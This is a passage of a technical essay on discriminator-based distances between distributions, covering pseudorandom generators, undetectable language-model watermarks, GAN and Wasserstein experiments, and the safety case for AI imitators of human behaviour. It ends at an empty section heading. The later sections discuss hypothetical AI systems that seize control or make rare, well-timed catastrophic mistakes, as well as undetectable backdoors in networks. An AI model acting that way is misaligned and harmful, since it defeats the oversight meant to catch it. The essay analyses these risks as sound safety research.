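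This last step makes the detailed theorem slightly weaker than the paper's opening summary, in which the gap is smaller than every inverse power of the dimension. A smaller ξ reduces the gap but makes the generator steeper. With normal noise as input and a polynomial Lipschitz constant, the generator can reduce the gap to any inverse power of the dimension chosen in advance, against discriminators with a given limit on their slope. The stronger claim holds when the input is random bits.

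### How strong is the assumption?

Chen and colleagues cite proofs that several broad families of algorithms cannot break Goldreich's construction. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Distinguishing Distributions and Applications to Security of Goldreich's PRG* (2020) proves the same, for suitable predicates, of algorithms that read the output as a stream with limited memory. These proofs do not cover every efficient algorithm.

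At particular seed lengths, the construction can be much weaker than its designers expected. Yang and colleagues attack the Tri-Sum-And version by guessing some seed bits. Once one input of an AND is known, the equation for that output bit becomes linear, and with enough linear equations they can solve for the rest of the seed. A refined version of the attack breaks 512-bit seeds, which earlier researchers had proposed for 80-bit security (2^80 steps to break), in about 2^52 steps. It breaks 4,096-bit seeds, proposed for 128-bit security, in about 2^78 steps. The attacks still take exponential time in the seed length if the output is not too long, so they do not refute the assumption.

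They do affect how to read an experiment by Chen and colleagues, which used Tri-Sum-And with 50 seed bits and 200 output bits. The target was uniform on 200-bit strings, so total variation is at least 1 − 2^(−150) by the seed-counting argument. Chen and colleagues trained four discriminators with one to four hidden layers of 200 ReLU units each. On test data, all four losses stayed above that of a discriminator that always answers ½, so none learned to separate the distributions.

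But a 50-bit seed is far too short to be secure. An earlier attack, which Yang and colleagues describe, needs on average at most about n²/(2d) + 1 binary guesses for n seed bits and d output bits. Here that means seven guesses, or 128 combinations. For each one, a program would solve a small system of linear equations and check whether the resulting seed reproduces the string. A random string would almost never pass. So a test that takes little computation exists, but training did not find it. The discriminators had only about 40,000 to 160,000 weights, so they may have been too small to carry out such an attack. The experiment shows that ordinary training can easily miss a difference, but it is not evidence that every polynomial-size discriminator would miss it.

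Chen and colleagues show that proving even a much weaker result without the assumption would be a breakthrough in complexity theory. Suppose someone proved that an explicit generator with somewhat more than m log m outputs fools all constant-depth ReLU discriminators of slightly more than linear size. Now consider strings drawn half from the generator and half from the uniform distribution. Any circuit that could tell noticeably better than chance whether each string is a possible output of the generator would also distinguish the two distributions. The proof would therefore show that this task is hard for every circuit that such discriminators can simulate.

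Those circuits include threshold circuits, whose gates compare a weighted sum with a cutoff, because two ReLU units can form a steep ramp that replaces each gate. The proof would settle a long-standing open problem by showing that small constant-depth threshold circuits cannot compute everything that ordinary logarithmic-depth circuits can (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹). When Chen and colleagues wrote, the best lower bound for constant-depth threshold circuits was only slightly more than linear and dated from 1997.

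### A watermark that only the key-holder can detect

Watermarks for language models are an example in ordinary text. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) change how a model makes its random choices so that someone with a secret key can recognize its responses. Let P be the original model's distribution over responses to some prompt, and let Q be the watermarked distribution for one fixed key.

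They first write each token, the unit of text that the model produces, as a string of bits. GPT-4 has 100,277 tokens, so 17 bits are enough. The model supplies the probability p that the next bit is 1. To choose the bit, the watermarking program takes a number u between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if u ≤ p. If u is uniformly random, the bit is 1 with probability exactly p, as in the original model. But a key-holder who can recompute u can look for a correlation. The detector gives each bit the score

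ln(1/u) if the bit is 1, and ln(1/(1 − u)) if the bit is 0

The average score is 1 in text written without the key and 1 + H ln 2 in watermarked text, where H is the entropy of the bit, measured in bits. The detector needs neither the prompt nor the model's probabilities.

Suppose a response has 10,000 bits, or about 590 tokens, and contains 1,000 bits of entropy. The expected total score is 10,000 without the watermark and 10,693 with it. The standard deviation without the watermark is 100, so the difference is almost seven standard deviations. The threshold in the proof is much stricter because it has to make false alarms negligible. With the same entropy per token and a security parameter of 128, a response would need about 200,000 tokens to reach that threshold. Christ and colleagues leave open whether a better scheme could work with less entropy.

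The numbers u come from a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose values no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. Reusing the same numbers for every response would create detectable patterns, so the program produces the beginning of each response with true randomness until it has used a set amount of entropy. For each later bit, the program feeds this beginning, which almost never occurs twice, and the bit's position into the pseudorandom function.

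If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the watermarked model Q from the original model P, even if it chooses prompts based on earlier outputs. Yet for a fixed key, P and Q are far apart, because the key and the beginning of a response determine the rest. If the rest has 1,000 bits of entropy under P, the reverse KL is about 693 nats on average over keys, and the forward KL is infinite. When the text has enough entropy for the detector to work, total variation is close to 1.

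With the watermark, unlike in the construction of Chen and colleagues, a polynomial-size discriminator can separate P from Q, because a network of moderate size can contain the key and run the detector. If the discriminator class includes that network, the neural-network distance is large, but an efficient training procedure without the key cannot find the network. The distance measured by training a discriminator can therefore be near zero when the true neural-network distance is near its maximum.

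More data would not help such a procedure. Christ and colleagues show that a test with unlimited computing time can try every key and count how many responses each one flags. If the watermark is almost always detectable with the key, their proof uses about 20 responses per bit of the key. For a 128-bit key that is about 2,560 responses, but the test must try 2^128 keys.

*SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, notes that only this computational kind of undetectability is possible. Such undetectability also means that watermarking cannot noticeably change any efficiently computable measure of quality, since that measure could then be used to detect the watermark. *Reject and Report* (2026) proves a similar result for image generators, assuming that its encryption looks random and its pseudorandom number generator is secure.

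### Generators that escape the theorem

Limits on a generator's size, depth and slope do not exclude the constructions of Chen and colleagues. An efficient inverse does. If a small network h could recover the seed from an output of G, a test could recover the seed, run G again and compare the results. For continuous outputs, the corresponding discriminator is

f(x) = min(1, |x − G(h(x))|)

This discriminator equals 0 on every output of G and is positive elsewhere, so it detects any target that does not lie on the surface of G's possible outputs. Distinguishing two generators that fill the same space requires a different discriminator, such as the log-density ratio. Both discriminators are available for the invertible generators of Bai and colleagues. The generator of Chen and colleagues has no continuous inverse, because its ramps send almost all noise values to finitely many points.

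The counting argument can also fail when the target has low intrinsic dimension. If P lies on an s-dimensional surface, 2^m well-placed points can come within roughly 2^(−m/s) times the surface's size of every point on it. With 128 seed bits and s = 20, that factor is about 0.012, so a generator confined to 2^128 points may still be close to P in W1. Using fewer seed bits would reduce the number of outputs, but it would also make the generator easier for a discriminator to detect. With 20 seed bits, there are only about a million possible outputs, and a network with a million units can list them all.

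Low entropy offers similar protection for text. Christ and colleagues prove that if a scheme watermarks a noticeable fraction of responses with at most t bits of entropy, a test can detect the watermark with a number of queries exponential in t. For ten bits, there are at most 1,024 such responses, so the test can easily estimate the probability of each one.

### Does training lead to such generators?

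Chen and colleagues concede that ordinary training is quite unlikely to produce the generator in their proof, which someone would have to build deliberately. They suggest that training may favor generators for which a small distance does imply closeness. This is reasonable, but nobody has proved it as a general theorem, and *Learning (Very) Simple Generative Models Is Hard* (2022) limits how general such a theorem could be. Its result applies to algorithms that learn about P only through approximate averages of functions they choose, much as a GAN learns through its discriminators. For some targets generated by ReLU networks with a single, very small hidden layer, every such algorithm needs more than polynomially many averages to get within a certain constant of P in total variation. The proof uses networks whose outputs, like the ±1 coin, match the low-order moments of the normal distribution,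 and it requires no cryptographic assumption.

Chen and colleagues' theorem also applies only if the generator has brought the distance close to zero for every polynomial-size discriminator. Current image generators do not seem to meet this condition. *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (2026) reports that trained classifiers can still distinguish real color images from the output of every generator it tested. Their accuracy falls to about 50% only when most of the content has been removed, for example by shrinking the images to 4 × 4 pixels.

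Chen and colleagues also ask whether closeness in W1 is too strong a goal. If no efficient algorithm can tell Q from P, samples from Q should serve people and practical applications as well as samples from P. Some later work adopts this view. *Defensive Generation* (2026) constructs models that pass a chosen collection of computational tests and does not claim that they are close in statistical distance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls closeness in a restricted neural distance weaker but more useful, since the strong distances can be large even for a perfectly representative sample.

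This argument is sound for events that a small network can recognize, since a small neural-network distance limits how much more often they occur under Q than under P. It fails for events that only a key-holder can recognize, and such events can matter. Christ and colleagues mention work from 2022 that used cryptography to plant undetectable backdoors in neural networks. The target can also contain hidden structure, such as encrypted messages in human writing. A generator that replaced these messages with random characters would pass every efficient test that doesn't use the key, but the recipient could no longer recover the messages.

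## What have experiments on trained generators found?

Chen and colleagues' theorem concerns generators that someone would have to build on purpose. Testing whether ordinary training also produces generators with a small neural-network distance and a large KL or W1 requires measuring both for the same generator, which is difficult. Estimating the neural-network distance requires freezing the generator and training a new discriminator until its gap stops growing. The loss recorded during GAN training doesn't measure this distance, because the discriminator gets only a few updates before the generator changes again. Computing KL requires densities, and W1 is hard to estimate in more than a few dimensions.

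### Synthetic targets

Bai and colleagues first worked in the plane, where samples give a good estimate of W1. Their targets were the unit circle and the Swiss roll, a spiral of points (z cos 4πz, z sin 4πz) with z uniform between 0.25 and 1. The generator mapped two noise values to a point through two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. The discriminator had hidden layers of the same size and a single output, and they updated it ten times for each generator update. To measure the neural-network distance, they trained a separate discriminator from scratch on fresh samples.

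On both curves, the neural-network distance and W1 fell together. Both were large after 500 iterations, and after 10,000 the generated points lay very close to the target curve. Bai and colleagues show this in plots and give no correlation coefficient. The agreement is encouraging because their theorems do not cover these targets, but the test is easy to pass, since almost any two measures of error fall together while a generator improves. Also, in two dimensions the general bound for single ReLU units already has an exponent of 2/5, so a small neural-network distance limits W1 fairly well even for arbitrary generators.

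The experiments with invertible generators follow the theory more closely. The target was the output of a randomly chosen invertible network with two layers and ten noise inputs, so it was realizable. The activation function was a leaky ReLU with slope ½ for negative inputs, and the weight matrices scaled vectors by factors between 0.5 and 2. Since the target and generator densities both have formulas, averaging their log ratio over samples from the target estimates the forward KL.

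The discriminators had the form that the theorem prescribes, except that a small trainable network replaced one of the prescribed functions, which jumps because the leaky ReLU has a kink. Bai and colleagues limited the discriminator's slope either by keeping the weights within fixed limits or by adding a gradient penalty, a term in the loss that grows as the slope departs from 1. They ran each version from six random starting points.

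The forward KL began at about 10 to 30 nats and fell below 1 nat in the best run. The neural-network distance, measured with a newly trained discriminator, followed KL both within and across runs, while the training loss followed it much less closely. The gradient penalty lowered both KL and the neural-network distance, which suggests that the worse results without it came from poor optimization. Generators trained with ordinary discriminators, with hidden layers of 50 and 10 units, also converged well, but the neural-network distance followed KL less closely across runs.

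Bai and colleagues call this strong evidence that the generators found the true distribution and did not drop parts of it. But a forward KL of 1 nat is a loose limit. Within it, a generator can give a total probability of only 3.5% to a set of outputs that has probability 50% under the target P. An event with probability one in a million under P could have a probability of up to 63% under the generator's distribution Q.

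To remove the effect of training, another experiment compared pairs of generators in which one was a copy of the other with a little random noise added to its weights. The distance between them was the largest gap found by any of five separately trained discriminators. The correlation between the logarithm of this distance and the logarithm of J, the sum of the forward and reverse KL, was 0.73 for the prescribed discriminators and 0.75 for the ordinary ones, so the prescribed form had no advantage in this test. Squaring the correlations shows that one logarithm accounts for a little over half of the variance in the other.

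With the prescribed discriminators, most pairs lay near the line δ = 100J, so J was typically about a hundredth of the theorem's upper limit, δ. With the ordinary discriminators, Bai and colleagues compare the points with the curve δ = 3√J. Small changes to the weights should produce a square root, because a discriminator's gap grows in proportion to the change, while J grows with its square. A few pairs had a large KL, mostly because the noise had left the weight matrices outside the theorem's limits.

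Adding random noise to the weights is a mild test because the noise isn't directed toward differences that the discriminators cannot detect. Training does push the generator toward such differences, although in these experiments its effect on KL was harmless.

### Likelihood on real images

The density of real images is unknown, so we can't compute KL(P||Q) directly. But an invertible generator gives log q at any image, and the average of −log q over test images estimates KL(P||Q) plus a constant that depends only on P. The constant cancels when we compare two generators, so the difference between their averages estimates the difference between their KL(P||Q) values.

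*Flow-GAN* (Grover, Dhar and Ermon, 2017) used this to compare three ways of training the same generator: maximizing the likelihood of the training images, adversarial training with a Wasserstein GAN loss and a gradient penalty, and a hybrid that added the log-likelihood to the adversarial objective. The generator was a NICE network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a Real NVP network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. Layers in these networks leave some coordinates unchanged and use them to compute a shift for the others. Real NVP also rescales the shifted coordinates. The matrix of derivatives for such a layer is triangular, so its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries.

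They scored the samples with a pretrained classifier. The Inception score is high if the classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. The MODE score is a variant that also compares the classes with those in the real data.

| Training | CIFAR-10 test loss (bits per dimension) | CIFAR-10 Inception score | MNIST test loss (nats) | MNIST MODE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
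| Likelihood | 3.54 | 2.92 | −3,334.56 | 7.42 |
| Adversarial | 8.53 | 5.76 | −1,604.09 | 9.24 |
| Hybrid | 4.21 | 3.90 | −3,342.95 | 9.37 |

Lower losses and higher scores are better. Adversarial training produced much better samples but much worse likelihoods than likelihood training. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference of 4.99 bits per dimension comes to about 15,300 bits, or 10,600 nats. Since KL is never negative, the forward KL of the adversarially trained generator was at least about 10,600 nats. A uniform distribution over pixel values would have a loss of 8 bits per dimension. The adversarially trained generator had a loss of 8.53, so it assigned real photographs a lower average log density than uniform random noise would.

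As adversarial training went on, the adversarial loss fell and the samples improved, but the negative log-likelihood mostly rose, meaning the likelihood got worse. It rose equally on training and validation images, so Grover and colleagues conclude that the generator was not simply memorizing its training data.

Much of this could be measured only because the generator was invertible, which allows its likelihood to be computed exactly. The usual substitute for exact likelihood is kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on each generated sample and adds up the bumps. On CIFAR-10, this method put the adversarially trained generator only 0.46 bits per dimension behind the one trained on likelihood, when the exact gap was 4.99. It also ranked the hybrid first, although the hybrid's exact likelihood was worse than that of the generator trained on likelihood.

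Grover and colleagues also tested a generator designed to memorize, which picks a training image at random and adds Gaussian noise. For some noise levels, it beat the adversarially trained generator on both likelihood and sample score, on both datasets. A high sample score therefore does not rule out the kind of memorization that, in theory, neural-network distances fail to detect.

### Why the likelihood got worse

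Bai and colleagues infer from the very large KL that an invertible network cannot produce the distribution of real images. If it could, and the discriminators could represent the log-density ratios, a small neural-network distance would have meant a small KL.

This inference requires the neural-network distance to have been small, and the falling training loss does not establish that. Bai and colleagues doubt that GANs trained on real images reach a small distance, noting that a well-trained discriminator can often still distinguish their outputs from the data. They conjecture that poor optimization causes the lack of variety seen in practice. If the distance was large, the theorem implies nothing about KL, and the Flow-GAN results do not show whether real images are realizable.

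On MNIST, the hybrid used the same NICE architecture as the adversarially trained generator, but its log-likelihood was about 1,740 nats higher and its sample score was slightly better. The architecture therefore allowed a generator with good samples and a far smaller KL, but adversarial training alone did not produce one. A poor fit between the generator family and the data therefore cannot fully explain the adversarially trained generator's low likelihood.

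Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the log-density ratio may be infinite, or too large for any reasonable combination of discriminators. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let P be a normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions with standard deviation 0.001 in every direction, and Q the same distribution with its standard deviation divided by 3.2. The forward KL is about 10,600 nats, as large as the whole difference on CIFAR-10. But W1 is at most 0.04, so no discriminator with slope at most 1 can have a gap above 0.04. The log-density ratio is far steeper, with a slope of about 500,000 at a typical point of P.

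Grover and colleagues added uniform noise to every pixel to give the data a density. The noise is invisible, with a standard deviation of about 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A generator that reproduced the images well but made this noise too small could have a very poor likelihood. Their figures do not show whether this happened. But a large KL can occur with a small W1, as in the example of the two normal distributions, so the poor likelihoods alone are not evidence that the generators dropped whole kinds of images.

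One could distinguish between these explanations by freezing the adversarial and hybrid generators for MNIST and training new discriminators against each until their gaps stopped growing. If the hybrid had the smaller distance, the original adversarial training would have failed to minimize the distance. If the adversarially trained generator had the smaller distance, a smaller neural-network distance would have coincided with a much larger KL.

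### Do trained discriminators estimate W1?

The Wasserstein GAN was meant to minimize W1, using its discriminator to approximate the best 1-Lipschitz function. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) tested this approximation in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*. They took two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and used linear programming to compute the exact W1 between them, which was 41.21. They then trained a discriminator with a gradient penalty on the same two sets for 300,000 updates. In GAN training, the discriminator typically receives at most ten updates before the generator changes.

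A penalty discourages steep slopes but does not rule them out, so Stanczuk and colleagues divided the discriminator's gap by the largest slope they observed. The resulting estimate was about a tenth of the true W1. Changing the penalty strength, batch size, learning rate and architecture did not bring the estimate up to the true W1. The true maximum slope may be larger than the one they observed, which would make the correct estimate even lower.

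This shows that the trained discriminator was far from the best 1-Lipschitz function for these two sets, though a better one may not be desirable. If the two sets were drawn at random from one collection, the true W1 between their underlying distributions is 0. Most of the 41.21 is then sampling error, like the distance of at least 1.1 between two samples from the same Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions. A discriminator could reach 41.21 only by fitting the individual images, and one that generalizes should give a much smaller value.

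Stanczuk and colleagues also trained a generator on eight Gaussians in the plane, where sampling error is a smaller problem. At the end of training, W1 was 6.92 times the normalized loss. Sampling error may account for part of this factor, because they estimated W1 from 1,000 points per distribution, and even two samples from the same mixture have a nonzero W1 distance between them.

More accurate estimates of W1 between batches did not produce better images. Stanczuk and colleagues trained generators on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, using a 2019 method by Mallasto and colleagues that replaces the slope limit with a direct calculation over the images in each batch. The method's loss closely matched the batch W1, but the generated faces were blurry. Training with the gradient penalty produced realistic faces, even though it estimated W1 poorly.

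As in the earlier Gaussian example, a constant output ranks above a perfect generator in these data. A batch of copies of the average face had an expected W1 of 47.91 from a random batch of real faces. For a batch of cluster centers, each a blurry blend of similar faces, it was 39.44. A second batch of real faces was farther away than either, so training a generator to minimize batch W1 favors blurry faces over realistic ones.

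Sampling error does not seem to be the only cause of the blur. Stanczuk and colleagues repeated the training with the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed relative of W1. With enough smoothing, its value for two samples of 500 points from the same 20-dimensional Gaussian is already close to its true value of 0. The images stayed blurry even when the program computed the divergence exactly for each batch instead of training a discriminator. They attribute the blur to the pixel-by-pixel distance that both measures use. By that distance, a photograph can be closer to an unrelated picture than to a slightly altered copy of itself.

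The title of their paper claims more than this evidence supports. The wrong distribution minimizes batch W1, but the true W1 is zero only for the target distribution, which is not blurry. The experiments do not show what a generator would produce if training could minimize the true W1. They do suggest that, for images, a bound on pixel-based W1 must be very small to rule out the differences people notice.

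### The direction of the gradient

A generator's update uses the discriminator's slope at each output, which indicates where to move that output, and not the value of the loss. A discriminator could therefore estimate W1 badly and still move the generator's outputs in the right direction. *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?* (Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev, 2022) tested this on pairs of distributions for which the exact W1 and the correct gradient were known.

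To build a pair, they choose a 1-Lipschitz function u of the form

u(x) = the smallest value, over n, of |x − aₙ| + bₙ

with random points aₙ and random numbers bₙ. Almost everywhere, u falls at the maximum rate of 1 along a straight line toward one of the points aₙ. They then take samples from one distribution and slide each sample x some way down its line to a new point T(x), which gives a sample from the other distribution. The distance moved equals the drop in u, so the average distance moved equals the gap of u. No transport plan can cost less than the gap of a 1-Lipschitz function, and hence this plan is the cheapest, its cost is W1, and the slope of u gives the correct gradient.

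The benchmark contains pairs of distributions in 2 to 128 dimensions, with 4 to 256 points aₙ. It also contains pairs of image distributions in 3,072 and 12,288 dimensions, with 1 or 16 points. For the images, Korotin and colleagues started from the outputs of GANs trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA and added a little noise. They tested ten ways of training a discriminator and an exact calculation of W1 between batches.

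None of the methods estimated W1 reliably in high dimensions. Their errors included both overestimates and underestimates, and were usually substantial. Their gradient estimates were more accurate. Korotin and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the estimated and correct gradients, averaged over the distribution, so that 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. On the images, the two penalty methods and one method that learns the transport map scored above 0.9. Scores were lower but still positive for keeping the weights inside a fixed range, as the original Wasserstein GAN did, and for spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input.

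Two gradients of equal length with a cosine of 0.9 still differ by about 45% of that length. Only the method that learns the transport map also came close to the correct gradient in length.

The exact calculation between batches was accurate in low dimensions. In high dimensions it greatly overestimated W1, and its gradient was nearly unrelated to the correct one. This agrees with the results of Stanczuk and colleagues, whose generators also followed batch distances closely and produced blurry faces. The image pairs were easier than some of the pairs with 128 or fewer dimensions, perhaps because the images lie close to a surface of much lower dimension.

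By construction, a simple function distinguishes the two distributions in every benchmark pair. With a single point a₁, that function is the distance from a₁. The benchmark therefore does not test the cases that cause trouble in theory, such as a memorized sample or a pseudorandom generator. Chen and colleagues tested such a case in their Tri-Sum-And experiment, and the discriminators detected no difference. Korotin and colleagues also kept both distributions fixed, so they did not measure whether gradient errors accumulate as a generator trains.

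### A weaker distance with better samples

A weaker distance might give better results if training depends more on useful gradients than on an accurate distance. Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues offer recent evidence for this with BOLT-GAN, which limits the discriminator's outputs to values between 0 and 1 but otherwise keeps the architecture, optimizer settings and gradient penalty of a standard Wasserstein GAN. For CIFAR-10 images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the space has a diameter of about 55, so their bound for the full Lipschitz class allows the distance under this limit to be as small as W1/55.

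The comparison of generators used the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), for which lower is better. After 20 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data, FID was 44.2 with the limited discriminator and 60.0 with the standard one. On bedroom photographs, the scores were 28.4 and 102.5, respectively. Both methods had the same short training, so the scores reflect how quickly each improves, and the ranking could change with longer training.

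FID compares only the means and covariances of features that a pretrained network computes from the images. It therefore cannot distinguish feature distributions that share the same mean and covariance, just as the quadratic discriminators could not distinguish the ±1 coin from a normal distribution.

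## Do the conditions hold for imitators of open-ended human behavior?

Closeness between P and Q matters most when the target is human behavior, such as the text someone writes or the actions they take on a computer. Several researchers have proposed building safe AI systems by imitating people, because a close imitator should almost never do what the person would almost never do.

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person and easy to distinguish from one. Because they expect an advanced imitator to imitate well, they conclude that it would very probably not do this.

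### From an informal argument to a theorem

Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* builds the same idea into a training game much like a GAN. Hugh, a human, and Arthur, an AI system, perform a task. A second AI system, Eva, sees the outputs and guesses who produced each one, and Arthur's only goal is to fool her. Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognize a catastrophe, she can treat it as a sign that Arthur acted. This gives Arthur a reason to avoid catastrophes. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* describes a similar game for training a system to answer questions as a person would.

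If Eva can compute a discriminator that equals 1 on the catastrophic event E and 0 elsewhere, Q(E) is at most P(E) + δ, where δ is again the neural-network distance. But δ has to be as small as the risk one will accept. Suppose Hugh never causes E and Arthur causes it once in 10,000 tasks. Recognizing E raises Eva's success rate at telling them apart from 50% to only 50.005%. With 256 outputs per training step, E appears about once every 39 steps, so it contributes very little to the training signal. Arbital's essay also suggests rejecting any action that Eva attributes to Arthur. This filter could stop even a very rare catastrophe, provided Eva recognizes it the first time it appears.

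Rare errors could also come at well-chosen moments. Cohen and Hutter discuss a 2016 argument by Christiano about predictors that match all past human behavior and then make a few well-timed mistakes. They reply that a simpler hypothesis explains the same data, so a good learner is unlikely to prefer such a predictor. The case against such mistakes depends on this reply, because a few mistakes barely change any average and a small δ does not rule them out.

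*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves a formal version of the argument for an imitator that works without a discriminator. The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the person, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever it sees the person act. At each step, it gives every action the lowest probability that any of the highest-weighted models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, θ, the imitator asks the person to choose.

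If the correct model is among those considered, the minimum probability for an action is at most p, the person's probability of taking it. Asking the person adds θp, so the action's total probability is at most (1 + θ)p. The factors of 1 + θ multiply over a long interaction, but θ shrinks as the models come to agree. If the correct model stays among those considered, the reverse KL over t steps grows no faster than t^(2/3), so the average per step tends to zero. Cohen and colleagues also prove that an event's probability under the imitator tends to zero as its probability under the person does.

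This second guarantee is numerically very weak. Suppose there are two possible actions, the correct model has a prior weight of ½, and the chosen setting keeps this model under consideration with probability at least 90%. Over 2,000 steps, the bound on the imitator's probability falls below 1 only if the person's probability is below about 10^(−6,800).

The imitator did much better in a simulation, where it learned to choose restaurant features for a travel agent whose three clients quit if the choices stopped matching their tastes. It started with about half a million candidate models and asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, roughly 12,300 of which required a choice. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

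### The effect of length

Small differences between P and Q add up over a long text. Suppose every token is a choice between two words. The person picks the first word 50% of the time and the imitator picks it 43% of the time, independently at each position. The forward KL is then about 0.01 nats per token, or about 20 nats over 2,000 tokens.

The Bhattacharyya coefficient gives a lower bound on total variation. It is the sum of √(p(x)q(x)) over all texts x, and it is 1 if the distributions are equal and 0 if they share no outputs. Total variation is at least 1 minus the coefficient, because the smaller of p and q is never more than √(pq). If tokens are independent, their coefficients multiply. Here each token contributes a factor of about e^(−0.0025), so 2,000 tokens give about e^(−5), or 0.007, and total variation is at least 0.99.

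| Tokens | Forward KL (nats) | Overlap coefficient | Total variation | Least variation norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.998 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 28 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.007 | 0.998 | 564 |

Counting the first word is enough to tell the person from the imitator. In 2,000 tokens, the person uses it about 1,000 times and the imitator about 860 times, with a standard deviation of 22 for each.

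This imitator may be harmless, since it differs from the person only in a habit of style. But a KL of 20 nats is too large to support a safety argument. Guaranteeing that an event with probability one in a million under P has probability at most ten in a million under Q requires a reverse KL of at most about 0.000014 nats for the whole text, or 7 × 10^(−9) nats per token.

Real tokens depend on one another. KL still adds up over the text if we average each token's KL over the possible preceding texts, but the overlap coefficients no longer simply multiply. For example, P and Q might be identical on 99% of topics and differ by 2,000 nats on the remaining 1%. The total KL is again 20 nats, but total variation is at most 0.01.

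Length also raises the variation norm, the total weight needed to build the log-density ratio from discriminators. In the two-word example, the log ratio is 0.151 for each first word and −0.131 for each second word, so over 2,000 tokens its largest and smallest values differ by 564. If every discriminator outputs values between 0 and 1, a weighted sum of them can vary by no more than its total weight. The norm is then at least 564, however complex the discriminators are.

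The fraction of first words is a discriminator that reaches this minimum. Its gap is 0.07, and 564 × 0.07 gives 39.5 nats, the exact value of J, the sum of the forward and reverse KL. But a guarantee that covers every imitator training might produce has to use the largest norm in the family. If that is 564, δ must be at most 0.00018 to guarantee that J is at most 0.1 nats. Guaranteeing 0.000014 nats requires a δ of about 2.5 × 10^(−8). Since the sampling error falls like 1/√n, measuring a distance that small would take more than 10^15 texts.

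Real models can differ much more on single tokens. If the log ratio can vary by 5 nats per token, the norm is 10,000. Letting the discriminators' outputs grow with the length of the text would reduce the norm but increase their sampling error in proportion.

### Is the person in the model family?

Realizability requires that some setting of the imitator's weights give each output exactly the same probability as the person would, given the same prompt. This does not require copying the person's mind, but an exact match is still implausible. Cohen and colleagues make the same assumption and concede that it is infeasible in many contexts, because a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person.

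A larger family of models makes the assumption more plausible but loosens the bound on how often the imitator asks for help. Cohen and colleagues suggest using all programs that run in linear time, with a prior weight that halves for every additional bit of program length. If the program that describes the person has 1,000 bits, its weight is 2^(−1000). Their bound grows with the fourth power of the inverse weight, so here it exceeds 10^1200. They suggest that first watching the person for a while could raise the weight quickly if the candidate models make clearly different predictions.

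*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a toy experiment in which the student's family is too small to match the teacher. The student has a single peak, the teacher has several, and both choose among ten possible outputs. Adversarial training concentrated the student on the peaks it could reach, while ordinary training on the teacher's outputs spread its probability over all ten outputs. For safety, a missing behavior is usually less worrying than a new one, but the missing behavior could be a precaution, such as asking before deleting a file.

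Arbital's essay proposes changing the target instead. Hugh still has to complete the task, but he tries to do it in a way that Eva will mistake for Arthur's, which moves P toward the distributions that Arthur can produce. This works only if they have some method in common, so it fails if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl. Hugh also needs to understand how Eva tells them apart, which may be difficult when her judgment comes from a large network.

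### Computing the probability of a text

A language model generates text one token at a time and computes a probability for each possible next token. Adding the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens gives log q for the whole text. Language models therefore share the main advantage of invertible generators, which is that a network can compute their density.

This suggests a guarantee for distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. If the teacher is a known language model, a discriminator can contain copies of both models, run them on the text and subtract their log-probabilities to compute the log-density ratio exactly. A class with one such discriminator for every possible student has a variation norm of at most 1, so J ≤ δ. This is an inference from the log-ratio theorem of Zhang and colleagues, who did not apply it to language models. The teacher can be much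 larger than the student, because the theorem requires the discriminators to represent the log ratio but does not require P, the teacher's distribution, to belong to the generator's family. Bai and colleagues also note that their framework allows targets outside the family if the discriminators can represent the log ratio.

The two models should use the same tokens. Otherwise one model could produce the same text through many different token sequences, and the discriminator would have to add up all their probabilities.

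But anyone who can run the teacher this way hardly needs a discriminator, because they can estimate the reverse KL directly by drawing texts from the student and averaging log q − log p. Adversarial distillation is useful mainly when the teacher's owner sells access to its text but keeps its probabilities private. The ideal discriminator still exists in that case, but it has to be learned from samples and may have to be as large as the teacher.

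Nobody knows a formula for a person's log p. If the person belonged to a family of language models, pairs of models from that family would contain every log ratio, so realizability would imply this condition. Without realizability, one can only hope that some network approximates the log ratio closely. The approximation error ε enters the bound on J as 2ε, and errors accumulate with length. If the errors all have the same sign, keeping ε below 0.1 nats over 2,000 tokens requires an average error below 0.00005 nats per token.

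Action sequences are no harder than text in this respect. When a person and an imitator act in the same environment, the environment's responses have the same probabilities under P and Q. These probabilities cancel in the log ratio, leaving only the probabilities of the actions.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the ideal discriminator for the Bradley–Terry loss, a common training loss, computes the log ratio up to a constant that depends on the prompt. The loss compares a teacher's response with a student's response to the same prompt and is lower when the discriminator scores the teacher's higher. It is smallest when the difference between any two responses' scores equals the difference between their log ratios. The theorem assumes a finite set of responses, all with positive probability under both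 models, and a discriminator that can be any function. It therefore identifies the function that training should find, but does not show that a particular network can compute it.

### Zero probabilities

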